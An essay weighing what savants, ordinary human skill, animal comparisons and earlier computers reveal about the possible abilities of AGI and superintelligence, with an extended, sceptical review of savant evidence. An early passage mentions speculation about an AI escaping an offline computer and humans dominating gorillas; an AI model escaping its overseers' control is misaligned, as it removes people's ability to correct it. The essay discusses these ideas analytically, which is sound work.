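# What savants, ordinary humans and earlier AI systems can tell us about the abilities of AGI

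## The question, and what each kind of comparison can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can do about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a human, and do them at least as well. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, forecasters and critics disagree widely about what either could do. Since they can't examine either one, they tend to argue from savants with one extraordinary skill, the spread of ability among ordinary and expert people, animals, and existing AI systems. Many of those systems are narrow AI, meaning software for one task or a family of related tasks, such as playing chess or predicting how a protein folds.

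The definitions of AGI and superintelligence are less settled than they look, and some people who disagree about AGI have different systems in mind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first one will already be superhuman at many of them. It expects a superintelligence to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay on AI policy, reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially everything, a standard no human has ever met. A superintelligence need not beat humans at everything, though. *On the Unimportance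 of Superintelligence* (2021) has a diagram of an imaginary one that beats humans in 17 out of 20 domains, next to a piece of narrow software that beats them in two.

### Magic, helicopters and starships

One common view is that "intelligence is not magic", so even a very advanced AI would do nothing very strange. The opposing view is that humans can no more foresee what a superintelligence would do than a chimp could foresee a helicopter. Scott Alexander presented both views at the start of *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a May 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that is mostly about an AI model's skill at working out where photographs were taken.

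Alexander describes a debate in which speculators imagine an AI that escapes from a computer with no network connection, builds nanomachines out of simple components, or remakes the economy in months. More sober people answer that some of this may be physically impossible, in which case being very smart would not help. The speculators reply that everything looks impossible to a mind too weak to see how to do it. A chimp in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and there may be strategies as far beyond human thinking as using a helicopter is beyond a chimp's.

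The sober side has a good answer, which is that the step from chimp to human may have been a one-time gain. Humans have limited intelligence but possibly unlimited imagination. They cannot build starships, but they can tell stories about them, and if something much smarter built one, people would recognise it as the kind of thing they had expected. On this view there may be no more inventions that are beyond our imagination as a helicopter is beyond a chimp's, "just a lot of starships that might or might not get built."

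The starship reply is a claim about surprise, so someone who accepts it can still believe that a superintelligence would build the starship. A working starship would have the same consequences whether or not a novelist had described one first. The reply also separates knowing that a thing might exist from knowing how to make it, since people can picture the finished ship with no idea how its engine would work. Knowing how to make it is what matters when estimating what an advanced AI could do within days.

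A related weakness of the "not magic" slogan is that almost everyone agrees with it. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a reply posted in June 2025 by a user of the forum LessWrong called Expertium, grants that no intelligence can override the laws of physics, then points out that some exceptional people already do things that look magical to everyone else. Genewein and colleagues also partly agree with the slogan. They describe superintelligence as neither omniscient nor omnipotent and list what would constrain it: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the time that real-world experiments take, the limits of measurement, and results in logic and computer science about problems that no procedure can solve. But they also say it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating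 a whole human brain, is possible. To get from "not magic" to "nothing very strange", a sceptic needs some reason, which the slogan does not supply, to think the limits are close to what humans already do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done the most to popularise comparisons with animals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that a superintelligent AI might be to an average person roughly what an average person is to a beetle or a worm, a much larger gap than the one between a scientific genius and everybody else. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports a similar comparison between people and gorillas, two primates of which one dominates the planet and the other is close to extinction.

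Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Khatchadourian quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Two years later François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, answered with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

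*Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Davis reads Bostrom as saying that a supercomputer would be to a man as a man is to a mouse, and asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but has never been in a position to control mice. Davis adds that brains grew much more in the long period before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable leap in power.

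### Three uses of a comparison

People bring up chimps, savants and chess programs for different purposes, and an example that works well for one can work badly for another.

Sometimes the example is an existence proof, a real case showing that something is possible. If a human can do a thing, then some physical system can do it, so it is at least a reasonable guess that an advanced AI could too. The example then sets a lower bound on what advanced AI should at least be able to do, without implying how much further it could go. Keep the Future Human sets this kind of lower bound for superintelligence. It describes a great many AGIs, each well above the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination, and calls this "a bare baseline".

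Even an existence proof from brains applies to machines only if the ability does not depend on something only brains have. Genewein and colleagues make this premise explicit by assuming that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. They call this assumption widely accepted but not undisputed, and give the example of the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may involve physics no computer could reproduce.

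Other people use a comparison as a yardstick. The beetle, the mouse and the gorilla are each supposed to convey how far above humans a superintelligence would be. A yardstick needs a scale, and the animal comparisons are weakest here. Alexander's speculators talk of being "800 IQ points too dumb". The phrase is a joke, but it illustrates the problem: IQ scores rank people against other people, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so 800 points is about 53 standard deviations, and no human population could be used to calibrate a test that far out. Bostrom's figures for digital hardware are real ratios, but only of speed. *Superintelligence 5*, another post from the same reading group, summarises them as components ten million times faster than neurons, and signals between them about two million times faster. The same post observes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find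 a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of someone's thinking by ten would mean.

Theorists do have a single scale that covers beetles, people and machines. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so simple environments count for more. The score is provably uncomputable, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It shows that "much more intelligent than a human" can have a definite meaning, but we can't use it to determine whether the beetle or the mouse is the closer comparison.

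A comparison can also suggest a pattern of strengths and weaknesses. People have firm expectations about which abilities go together, for example that someone who can prove a hard theorem can also read a bus timetable. Applying such expectations to a machine is a separate inference from the other two, and a riskier one. Keep the Future Human gives two reasons to doubt that there is such a thing as "human-level" AI. The first is that people differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work. The second is that abilities that correlate in humans may correlate quite differently in AI, so that a machine would be far ahead in some respects while still behind in others. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect any actual system to have a jagged profile of abilities compared with humans.

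The pocket calculator shows that a comparison can do one of these three things without doing the others. It proved decades ago that a cheap machine can multiply better than any person alive. But it was worthless as a measure of how close machines were to human intelligence in general. It was also a poor guide to which abilities go together, since anyone who reasoned that a machine so good at arithmetic must be good at algebra homework would have been wrong for a long time.

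### What makes an argument from likeness work

All of these are arguments by analogy, and philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what separates good ones from bad ones. Paul Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the basic form. A source (the familiar case) resembles a target (the case in question) in known respects, and the source has some further feature. We can then infer, though never with certainty, that the target has that feature too, or one like it.

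In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments by analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Relations across the table are likenesses and differences between the two cases, while relations down a column are connections within one case, especially causal ones. The relations down the columns are usually the important ones, though most people judge an analogy by counting the likenesses across the table.

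An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why counting similarities fails. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys exactly the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups. It would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

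Hesse therefore required that the source and target share observable properties, that the shared properties be causally connected, in the source, to the feature one wants to predict, and that the target not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. These conditions are close to right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and a sulphurous smell, and inferred that pointed rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. His inference was good even though he had only a strong correlation and no known cause. What counts as "essential" also depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

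Bartha's own account keeps the core of Hesse's and relaxes the rest. It requires, first, a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection within the source between the shared features and the feature to be predicted. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means there is no critical difference between source and target. A difference is critical if it breaks that particular connection. Other differences do not matter, however striking. The psychologist Dedre Gentner gives a compatible definition in *Analogy* (2025), where an analogy is the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements look alike.

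Birds and aircraft give both a good argument and a bad one from the same pair of cases.

| | Birds (source) | Aircraft (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | heavier than air; wings; a source of power | heavier than air; wings; a source of power |
| Known differences | muscle, feathers, living tissue | engine, metal, no living tissue |
| Good inference | can stay in the air | can stay in the air |
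| Bad inference | flap their wings | must flap their wings |

To see why one inference works and the other fails, one has to go down the bird column and ask what keeps a bird up. In steady level flight the lift on the wings equals the weight, and lift is approximately

L = ½ · ρ · v² · A · C

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed through it, A the area of the wings, and C a number that depends on their shape and angle. Feathers and muscle do not appear in this formula, so their absence from an aircraft is no critical difference, and the argument that a machine could fly goes through. Flapping does not appear either. For a bird it is chiefly a way of keeping v high enough, and a propeller does that too. Even the source contained a warning, since vultures stay up for long stretches without flapping at all. Inventors who built machines with beating wings had a perfectly sound existence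 proof and read it as an instruction manual.

An argument from comparison can be stronger when the things compared are less alike. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. This argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though ancient Mars was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely. Genewein and colleagues list ways in which digital systems differ from people: anyone can copy them exactly, including their memories; they can run faster on better hardware; and their working memory can be far larger. Each of these differences likewise strengthens the argument that AI could do at least as well as a human at some task.

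The two conditions give us two questions to ask about any comparison. What produces the thing being predicted in the familiar case, and is that also present in the new one? These questions are not a formula for grading analogies. The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule justifies analogies and that everything depends on the facts of the particular case, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal schema for them.

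### The helicopter again

These questions are awkward to answer for the chimp-and-helicopter argument. The feature to be predicted is that the stronger party will do things the weaker party could not foresee, and the question is what produces this feature in the source case. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, answers that humans owe their dominant position to the ingenuity of their brains, and that every invention and theory has had to pass through a human intellect.

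Participants in the reading group were less sure. One asked why the key factor should be general intelligence rather than improvements in storing and passing on information. Another thought that a human 20,000 years ago was closer in capability to a chimp than to a modern person with the internet. A third replied that Stone Age humans, unlike chimps, had spread over the whole planet, which suggests that brains mattered a lot before there was much technology to inherit.

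A Stone Age person of 20,000 years ago had much the same brain as people today, and presumably could not have foreseen a helicopter any better than the chimp could. So the example does not isolate raw intelligence as the cause of the surprise. But if accumulated knowledge is enough to baffle a mind of the same quality, then an AI that accumulated knowledge much faster than people do could baffle them too, even if its intelligence were no better in quality than theirs.

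The "one-time gain" reply is best understood as a claim about a critical difference between chimps and humans. On this view, chimps fail to foresee helicopters because they lack open-ended imagination. Humans have it, so the chimps' failure doesn't show that humans would fail in the same way. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because anyone who tries to list the things no human could imagine will end up with an empty list whether or not such things exist. The Stone Age person is about the closest thing to a test that anyone has, and the result is mixed. A storyteller of that time could well have imagined a man who flies, but would have had nothing useful to say about rotor blades.

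Davis's elephant example raises a different doubt, about whether a gap in intelligence brings a matching gap in power. It seriously weakens the beetle and gorilla comparisons, because it shows that the same sort of difference in intelligence can accompany dominance in one pair of species and mutual indifference in another.

Critics of these arguments sometimes show that an analogy fails and wrongly infer that its conclusion is false. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the writer Michael Shermer's charge that most AI doomsday prophecies rest on a "false analogy" between human nature and computer nature, since humans have emotions and computers do not. The survey also records the reply that a mind with a very different architecture would be highly unpredictable, and therefore more worrying. Shermer may be right that we can't infer a machine's motives from a person's,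 but that only removes one source of evidence, and we would need separate evidence to be reassured about the machine.

### Possibility and ceilings

Success at a task is much stronger evidence about what is possible than a lack of success is. For any task that can be scored, let b be the best score anyone or anything has achieved, and m the best score that is physically possible. Because b ≤ m, a new record raises the lower bound on m, while a failure leaves that bound unchanged. No number of observations of b can put an upper limit on m unless we also know something about how the two are related.

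If b is the best human score, the headroom is the distance from b to m, which is how much better than the best human it is possible to be. People often tacitly assume that it is small. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and well-known sceptic about superintelligence, gave a counterexample in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Cegłowski remarked that someone who met a cheetah in pre-industrial times might have thought it impossible for anything to go faster. The cheetah was the fastest runner, but its speed was no evidence of how fast a motorcycle could go.

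Some authors doubt that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) finds it "not at all clear" that anything could improve on human-level intelligence by more than a small number of degrees, but the passage offers no mechanism that would impose such a limit. The arguments on the other side are somewhat stronger. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, notes that no natural law makes humans as intelligent as they could be. Bostrom goes further in a line quoted on organism.earth, calling humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The reasoning is that humans filled that niche because they got there first. Civilisation began as soon as some species was just clever enough to begin it, and evolution has had only a few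 thousand years since then to improve on the design. If so, it would be a considerable coincidence for the human level to lie near the maximum. The argument doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed that level, and the room for improvement may be much larger for some tasks than for others.

Failure to find something is stronger evidence when many capable people have looked hard, but it can still mislead. For about 25 years, most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. They had no proof, and relied largely on the fact that nobody had found a method that avoided this exponential growth. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI found one, with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).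 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes a method that Anthropic's own model found. Real limits come from theory, as with the speed of light, and the proven ones are mostly far above anything people can do today.

The lower bound shows that something is possible, but not when it will happen, what it will cost or how anyone will do it. A commenter on Expertium's post had little doubt that very dangerous AGI is possible in principle, and thought the real questions were how long it would take, how much it would cost and how centralised it would be. Forecasters who want a date have to start from another kind of known case, such as the speed of past progress, and then decide how much weight to give it.

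Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody could have predicted from watching them when light enough engines would be available. Leonardo da Vinci had the same proof when he drew flying machines in the 1480s as the Wright brothers had when they flew in 1903, but by then there were light petrol engines.

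## What savants can do, and how well it is documented

People who argue that a mind can do things that look impossible often point to savants. Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which someone with a marked cognitive or developmental disability also has an outstanding skill in at least one area. *Savant Syndrome* (Treffert, 2013) lists the usual areas as music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skill, and calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date). Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist, was for decades the best-known expert on the condition. Savants also have an enormous memory for the narrow subject of their skill, and for some savants that memory is the skill itself.

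Treffert puts savants at about one in ten autistic people, and one in 1,400 people with an intellectual disability or brain condition other than autism. Other estimates for autistic people are higher. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* gives 10 to 30%, and *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) cites up to 37%. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a savant. Treffert's scale, which he admits is subjective, runs from "splinter" skills, such as memorising number plates, to "prodigious" savants, whose skill would be astonishing in anybody. Fewer than 100 prodigious savants are on record, according to the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman's Scientific American article *Where do Savant Skills Come From?* Nearly all the savants cited in arguments about AI are prodigious, so the arguments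 rest on a few dozen people at most, and usually on the same three or four.

Some autistic people and some scholars object to the label "savant". The older term, "idiot savant", goes back at least to 1870, when the physician Édouard Séguin wrote of "the useless protrusion of a single faculty". *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants* (Straus, 2014) argues that the skills come from autism, not in spite of it. Autistic people commonly have intense interests, and outsiders say "savant" when the interest is one they admire. Straus prefers the phrase "autistic people who are good at things". In The Swaddle's *Not every autistic person is a savant*, an autistic writer describes people who, on hearing of the diagnosis, are visibly eager to ask about special abilities.

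The history of the label also gives some reason to distrust the evidence. Thomas Wiggins, a blind and apparently autistic pianist born into slavery in Georgia in 1849, toured as "Blind Tom". Straus points out that his managers made more money the more they exaggerated his disability and his talent. Audiences heard that he had no training, but he had professional teachers throughout his career and practised hard. A more recent case is Leslie Lemke, a blind pianist from Wisconsin. Treffert writes that Lemke, at 14, played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto flawlessly after hearing it once, as the theme music of a television film. Straus drew on the extensive video evidence and found a good but unexceptional technique, an unusually retentive memory that was "hardly flawless", and apparently no piece longer than a few minutes. The whole concerto lasts more than half an hour. Both accounts could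 be true if Lemke heard and played only the short excerpt that a film would use, but that would be a much smaller feat.

### Peek's books and Wiltshire's windows

Kim Peek, who died in 2009, was the main inspiration for the film *Rain Man*. Scientific American reports that he could memorise any text in one sitting and read two pages at once, one with each eye, and that he knew the Bible, the complete works of Shakespeare and about 12,000 other books. He could not dress himself or brush his teeth without help. He had no corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain.

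The number of books is much less certain than the missing corpus callosum, which is an anatomical fact. In an earlier article in the same magazine, published in 2006, Treffert and Daniel Christensen put the number at 9,000. Peek could certainly have read that many. At ten seconds a page, 12,000 books of 300 pages would take 10,000 hours, or about 40 minutes a day for 40 years. But the number doesn't show how much of the text he retained.

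A short test could have checked the claim fairly. Someone could have picked 30 pages at random from all the books Peek was said to have memorized, read out a line from each and asked him to continue. If he knew only 90% of the pages, he would get all 30 right about 4% of the time, so a perfect score would have been strong evidence that he knew more than 90%. Scientific American describes no such test. Treffert, the obvious expert witness, had also befriended Peek, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Tonight I saw a miracle*. Peek spent years answering strangers' questions in public, so there is little doubt that his memory for facts was extraordinary. The claim that he knew thousands of books word for word is a report, though it may be roughly right.

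Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic British artist, draws cities from memory. In 2009, after a helicopter flight of about 20 minutes, he drew New York on a sheet of paper nearly six metres long. He worked over several days in front of an audience, so the drawing itself is well documented.

A popular version of the story adds that Wiltshire drew the right number of windows and floors on every building. People who repeat this usually don't give a count or say who did the counting. The claim is hard to believe as stated, because the Empire State Building alone has about 6,500 windows, a 20-minute flight lasts 1,200 seconds, and a drawing from one viewpoint can't show every side of a tower. But Wiltshire would not have to remember each window separately, because windows come in rows and columns. If he remembered that a façade had 30 floors and 12 columns of windows, he could draw all 360 correctly.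 It is quite plausible that he got the count right on a few famous towers. Confirming it for every building would require comparing the drawing with photographs, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Accounts of Stephen Wiltshire's methods suggest that checking his drawings would turn up mistakes. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who travelled with Wiltshire and wrote about him in *An Anthropologist on Mars* (1995), noticed additions, omissions and revisions in the drawings. Treffert writes that savant artists generally begin to make such changes after years of close copying, leaving out a telephone pole or adding a tree.

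### Calendars

The evidence for calendar calculators is much better, because anyone with an almanac can check an answer in seconds. In any year, March and November begin on the same weekday, and Hughes and colleagues describe earlier work in which calendar savants named the weekday of 1 November faster if the previous question had been about 1 March. This suggests that they use the calendar's regularities and don't simply recall each date from memory. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* adds that they can also work in reverse, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday.

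Calendar calculation can be done with one remembered date and simple arithmetic. To find the weekday of 22 September 2015, a person can start by remembering that 1 March 2015 was a Sunday. March, April and May together have 92 days, which is 13 weeks and one day, so 1 June was a Monday. June, July and August also have 92 days, so 1 September was a Tuesday. 22 September was exactly three weeks later, so it was also a Tuesday.

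Finding the weekday for a date in another year takes one more step. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so each date moves forward one weekday a year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. From 22 September 1990 to 22 September 2015 there are 25 years and six leap days, so the weekday moves forward 31 days, or three after removing whole weeks. Since the 2015 date was a Tuesday, the 1990 date was a Saturday. The pattern repeats every 28 years, except around most century years, and repeats exactly every 400.

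Hughes and colleagues taught these rules, for the year 2015 only, to 13 autistic adults who reported savant skills, 10 autistic adults who did not, and 35 people with neither autism nor a savant skill. None of the savants could calculate dates beforehand. After about 35 minutes of online training, the people without autism got roughly 75% of the test dates right, compared with the 14% expected from guessing. The savants were no more accurate, and they were slower, taking about 18 seconds on the harder questions compared with 12 for the other groups. The researchers attributed this to more careful checking.

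So most people could learn the basic method in an afternoon. The experiment tells us less about how fast they could become, since taking 12 seconds over a date in one known year is much less impressive than answering instantly about 1914. But people without any disability have learned to answer that quickly. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* names two mathematicians, A. C. Aitken and John Conway, and suggests that few others do the same because few are interested enough. Conway programmed his computer to quiz him on random dates whenever he logged in, and he could usually answer within two seconds.

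### The twins who traded primes

*The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985) describes identical twins, John and Michael, whom Oliver Sacks met in a state hospital in 1966. They could name the weekday for dates across a span of 80,000 years, yet could not reliably add or subtract. One day Sacks found them exchanging six-digit numbers with obvious pleasure. At home he looked the numbers up in a book of tables and found that all of them were prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves. The next day he brought the book and joined in with an eight-digit prime. The twins were delighted and went on to longer numbers, eventually reaching 20 digits. Sacks could not check the numbers longer than ten digits, because his book stopped there.

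All this rests on Sacks's word, and even by his own account nobody confirmed the longest numbers. In 2007 the psychologist Makoto Yamaguchi published doubts about the story in the *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders*. The book of tables is a large part of the problem. There are 455,052,511 primes with ten digits or fewer. The mathematician Derrick Norman Lehmer's famously dense table of 1914 fitted 5,000 primes on a page, and at that density a complete table up to ten digits would need about 91,000 pages. Sacks may have misremembered the book, or owned one that listed only a selection of long primes, but in either case it could not have been relied on to confirm whatever numbers the twins said. More generally, Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker* in December 2025 that Sacks had admitted in his private journals to making up some details in his case histories.

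The claim about 20-digit primes also describes a much harder feat than the claim about six-digit ones. About one in five of the six-digit numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is prime, so even a guesser would often be right. Dividing a six-digit number by the 168 primes below 1,000 is enough to be certain. The same method can take 455 million divisions for a 20-digit number. Much quicker methods exist, but they involve multiplying and dividing very large numbers, and the twins could not do simple sums.

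The psychologists Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor documented a smaller version of the skill in "Factors and Primes" (1990). They tested a young autistic man who did not speak but could factor numbers and recognise primes. He was faster than a comparison subject with a mathematics degree, and seemed to use a familiar method, ruling out multiples of small primes. If the twins did anything like what Sacks described with the six-digit numbers, this method is probably where to look for an explanation.

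### Practice, or a brain that learns differently

One explanation of savant skills is long, obsessive practice, and the other is that savants' brains learn differently from most people's. Both could be true, since someone who learns a subject unusually easily may also want to spend all day on it.

The best evidence of what practice can do comes from a student who was not a savant. "Acquisition of a Memory Skill" (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, reports on Faloon himself, then an undergraduate of average intelligence and memory. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and Faloon tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed. At the start he could repeat about seven digits, as most people can. After about 230 hours of practice over more than a year and a half, he could repeat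 79.

Faloon was a keen long-distance runner, and had begun to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When digits made no sense as a time, he turned them into ages or dates. He then arranged these groups of three or four digits into larger groups, so that he always knew which group came next. When the experimenters switched from digits to consonants, his span fell back to about six. He had learned a way to encode digits, but his general short-term memory had not grown.

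The same thing happens with at least one savant. In 1985 John Sloboda, Hermelin and O'Connor tested an autistic man, whom they called NP, who had a verbal IQ of 62 and could repeat only five digits. They played him two unfamiliar piano pieces, which Straus identifies as a traditional one by Grieg and a more modernist one by Bartók. According to Scientific American, NP played the traditional piece back almost perfectly after about 12 minutes and no more than four hearings. None of the professional pianists who tried did half as well. The modernist piece had fewer notes but no ordinary key. By the third attempt, a professional could play its first 12 bars without a mistake, but NP was still making errors, became distressed and refused to go on.

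NP's memory was limited in the same way as Faloon's. Each could remember an astonishing amount of material that fitted a structure he knew well, but his memory for other material was ordinary or worse. Psychologists see this pattern in expert memory of all kinds. We would expect a human tape recorder to remember both kinds of material equally well.

Later work on memory athletes, who compete at memorising cards and numbers, supports the case for practice. In "Routes to Remembering" (2003), Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared ten exceptional memorisers with matched controls and found no difference in general intelligence or brain structure. Nine of the ten used the method of loci, a technique of placing items along an imagined route. In a 2017 study, Martin Dresler and colleagues trained beginners in the method for half an hour a day over six weeks. The beginners went from recalling about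 26 words in a list of 72 to about 62.

These studies show that practice can produce savant-like results in ordinary people. Most of the evidence on whether savants acquire their skills in the same way comes from questionnaires and psychological tests. Hughes and colleagues gave questionnaires to 44 autistic adults who reported a savant skill, 36 who did not, and 31 people without autism. The savants scored higher than the other autistic people on sensitivity to sights and sounds, interest in rules and systems, and technical and spatial thinking. They also scored higher on one of four measures of obsessiveness, which covered worry and getting things "just right". Their social skills were no worse, which counts against the theory that savants free up time and attention by ignoring other people.

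Hughes and colleagues read this as support for obsessive practice, but the support is rather thin. The difference was on one subscale out of four, which does not measure hours spent practising, and nobody independently tested the skills. They also mention an earlier study of savant children, in which the difference in obsessiveness came from a single question about becoming absorbed in a topic.

Some direct measurements support the case that savants learn differently. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that savant children had highly superior working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and did better than non-savants on tests of analytic skill. But NP's poor digit span shows that a savant can be weak in at least one common form of working memory.

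Some savants' skills also appear so early that practice alone is hard to accept as an explanation. Nadia, an autistic girl whom the psychologist Lorna Selfe described in 1977, was drawing realistic horses in perspective at about three and a half, when she had almost no language. The drawings survive. However much she drew, she had not had time for anything like an adult artist's training, and other small children who draw constantly do not draw like that. Peek's memory is also hard to explain by practice alone, if the reports about him are even partly accurate. Memory athletes depend on elaborate techniques, and nobody describes him using one.

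Treffert goes much further and proposes "genetic memory". He argues that some savants know things they never learned, so that knowledge must have come "factory installed". Kaufman replies in Scientific American that genes code for proteins, which are very different from knowledge of the calendar. He suggests that savants learn implicitly, absorbing regularities without instruction and without being able to state them, much as everyone learns the grammar of a first language. A child who stares at calendars all day takes in an enormous amount of data, but the skill would seem to come from nowhere to someone who never saw any lessons.

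Kaufman's explanation is much better, and it allows for both practice and differences in how people learn. Practice probably explains most of savants' skill with calendars, since an ordinary adult can make fair progress in 35 minutes. Something about how NP and Nadia learned was surely unusual too.

### Could a savant have new mental machinery?

If savants do learn differently, it matters whether their brains have the same mechanisms as other people's, with different settings, or some mechanism that other people lack, as bats have echolocation and people do not.

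Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gives a general argument against new machinery in the essay "The Psychological Unity of Humankind" (2008). It draws on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, and concerns complex adaptations, which are biological systems, such as the eye, that need many genes working together. It goes like this:

1. Evolution builds a complex adaptation in small steps. A gene that is useful only in the presence of another gene cannot spread until that other gene is already common.
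2. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a set of rare genes that work only as a set will almost never stay together.
3. By the time an adaptation has many interdependent parts, therefore, the genes for nearly all of them must be nearly universal in the species.
4. So people can differ in small ways, such as a single gene or the strength of an effect, but no one is born with a complicated working organ, or a complicated piece of mental machinery, that everyone else lacks.

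Yudkowsky illustrates the second step with an adaptation that needs six genes, each of which one person in ten carries. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each gene would almost always be in a body where it did nothing useful, so natural selection would hardly favour it.

The argument against new machinery is mainly about how the six genes came to fit together in the first place. If the combination appears once in a million births, evolution has almost no chance to refine it. That rate would come to about 8,000 people alive today, far more than the number of known prodigious savants, but this does not explain how the genes came to work together. Each gene could have spread because it was useful for something else, but then complicated machinery for arithmetic would have to have come together by luck.

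The argument rules out new complex machinery, but it is hard to apply because it doesn't establish which abilities would need any. Calendar calculation takes only a few facts and some counting in sevens, though many people would have guessed that it required a special faculty. Some other savant skill may result from a single unusual gene. That is consistent with the argument, and it would mean that a very small difference in the brain can produce very different performance.

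People who acquire savant skills after brain damage provide some separate evidence. Treffert describes the neurologist Bruce Miller's reports on 12 people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain, who developed exceptional skills in art or music as the disease progressed. He also mentions a boy who showed unusual mechanical ability after a bullet wound to the left side of the brain. These case reports seldom include measurements from before the damage, and some of the change may have been in interest rather than ability. Scientific American says that Miller's patients painted compulsively and repeated the same designs many times. But to the extent that the skills were new, whatever produced them must mostly have been there already, since brain damage can hardly build a complicated new mechanism.

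If Yudkowsky is right, savants show that ordinary human brains, when unusually configured or trained, can do things most people would have called impossible. This would prove that such abilities are possible, though mainly for human brains. Whether one AI could have all these skills at once is a separate question.

### Skills that computers already had

Most of these cases are out of date as evidence about AGI, because computers matched several savant skills decades ago. In 1951, 15 years before Sacks met the twins, J. C. P. Miller and David Wheeler used EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, to find a prime with 79 digits. A formula that the mathematician Christian Zeller published in the 1880s gives the weekday of any date with a handful of additions and divisions, and a very simple computer can run it. A camera can accurately record the windows of a building. Peek's 12,000 books, at half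 a megabyte of plain text each, would take up six gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

Like the pocket calculator, these machines were far from generally intelligent. So citing Peek or the twins to show what an AGI might do sets only a lower bound, which very simple machines passed long ago. NP's playing and Wiltshire's panoramas are better examples, because both involve a grasp of structure that is harder to program than a table of dates.

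Savants are more useful as evidence about how people judge difficulty. Observers found calendar calculation mysterious because few of them had learned the method, and they believed that savants could produce 20-digit primes on the word of one gifted writer, Oliver Sacks. They made both mistakes for much the same reason, which is that they judged each feat by how hard it would be for them. Almost nobody is impressed by the ability to get dressed, because most people find it easy. Kim Peek could not dress without help, and when computers could first store all the books he had memorized, no machine could have helped him put on a shirt.

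## Combining the abilities of many people in one system

Kim Peek knew thousands of books by heart but could not draw like Stephen Wiltshire, and nobody has suggested that Wiltshire had Peek's memory for books. A single AI might have both abilities and many more, and its owner could run thousands of copies of it at once.

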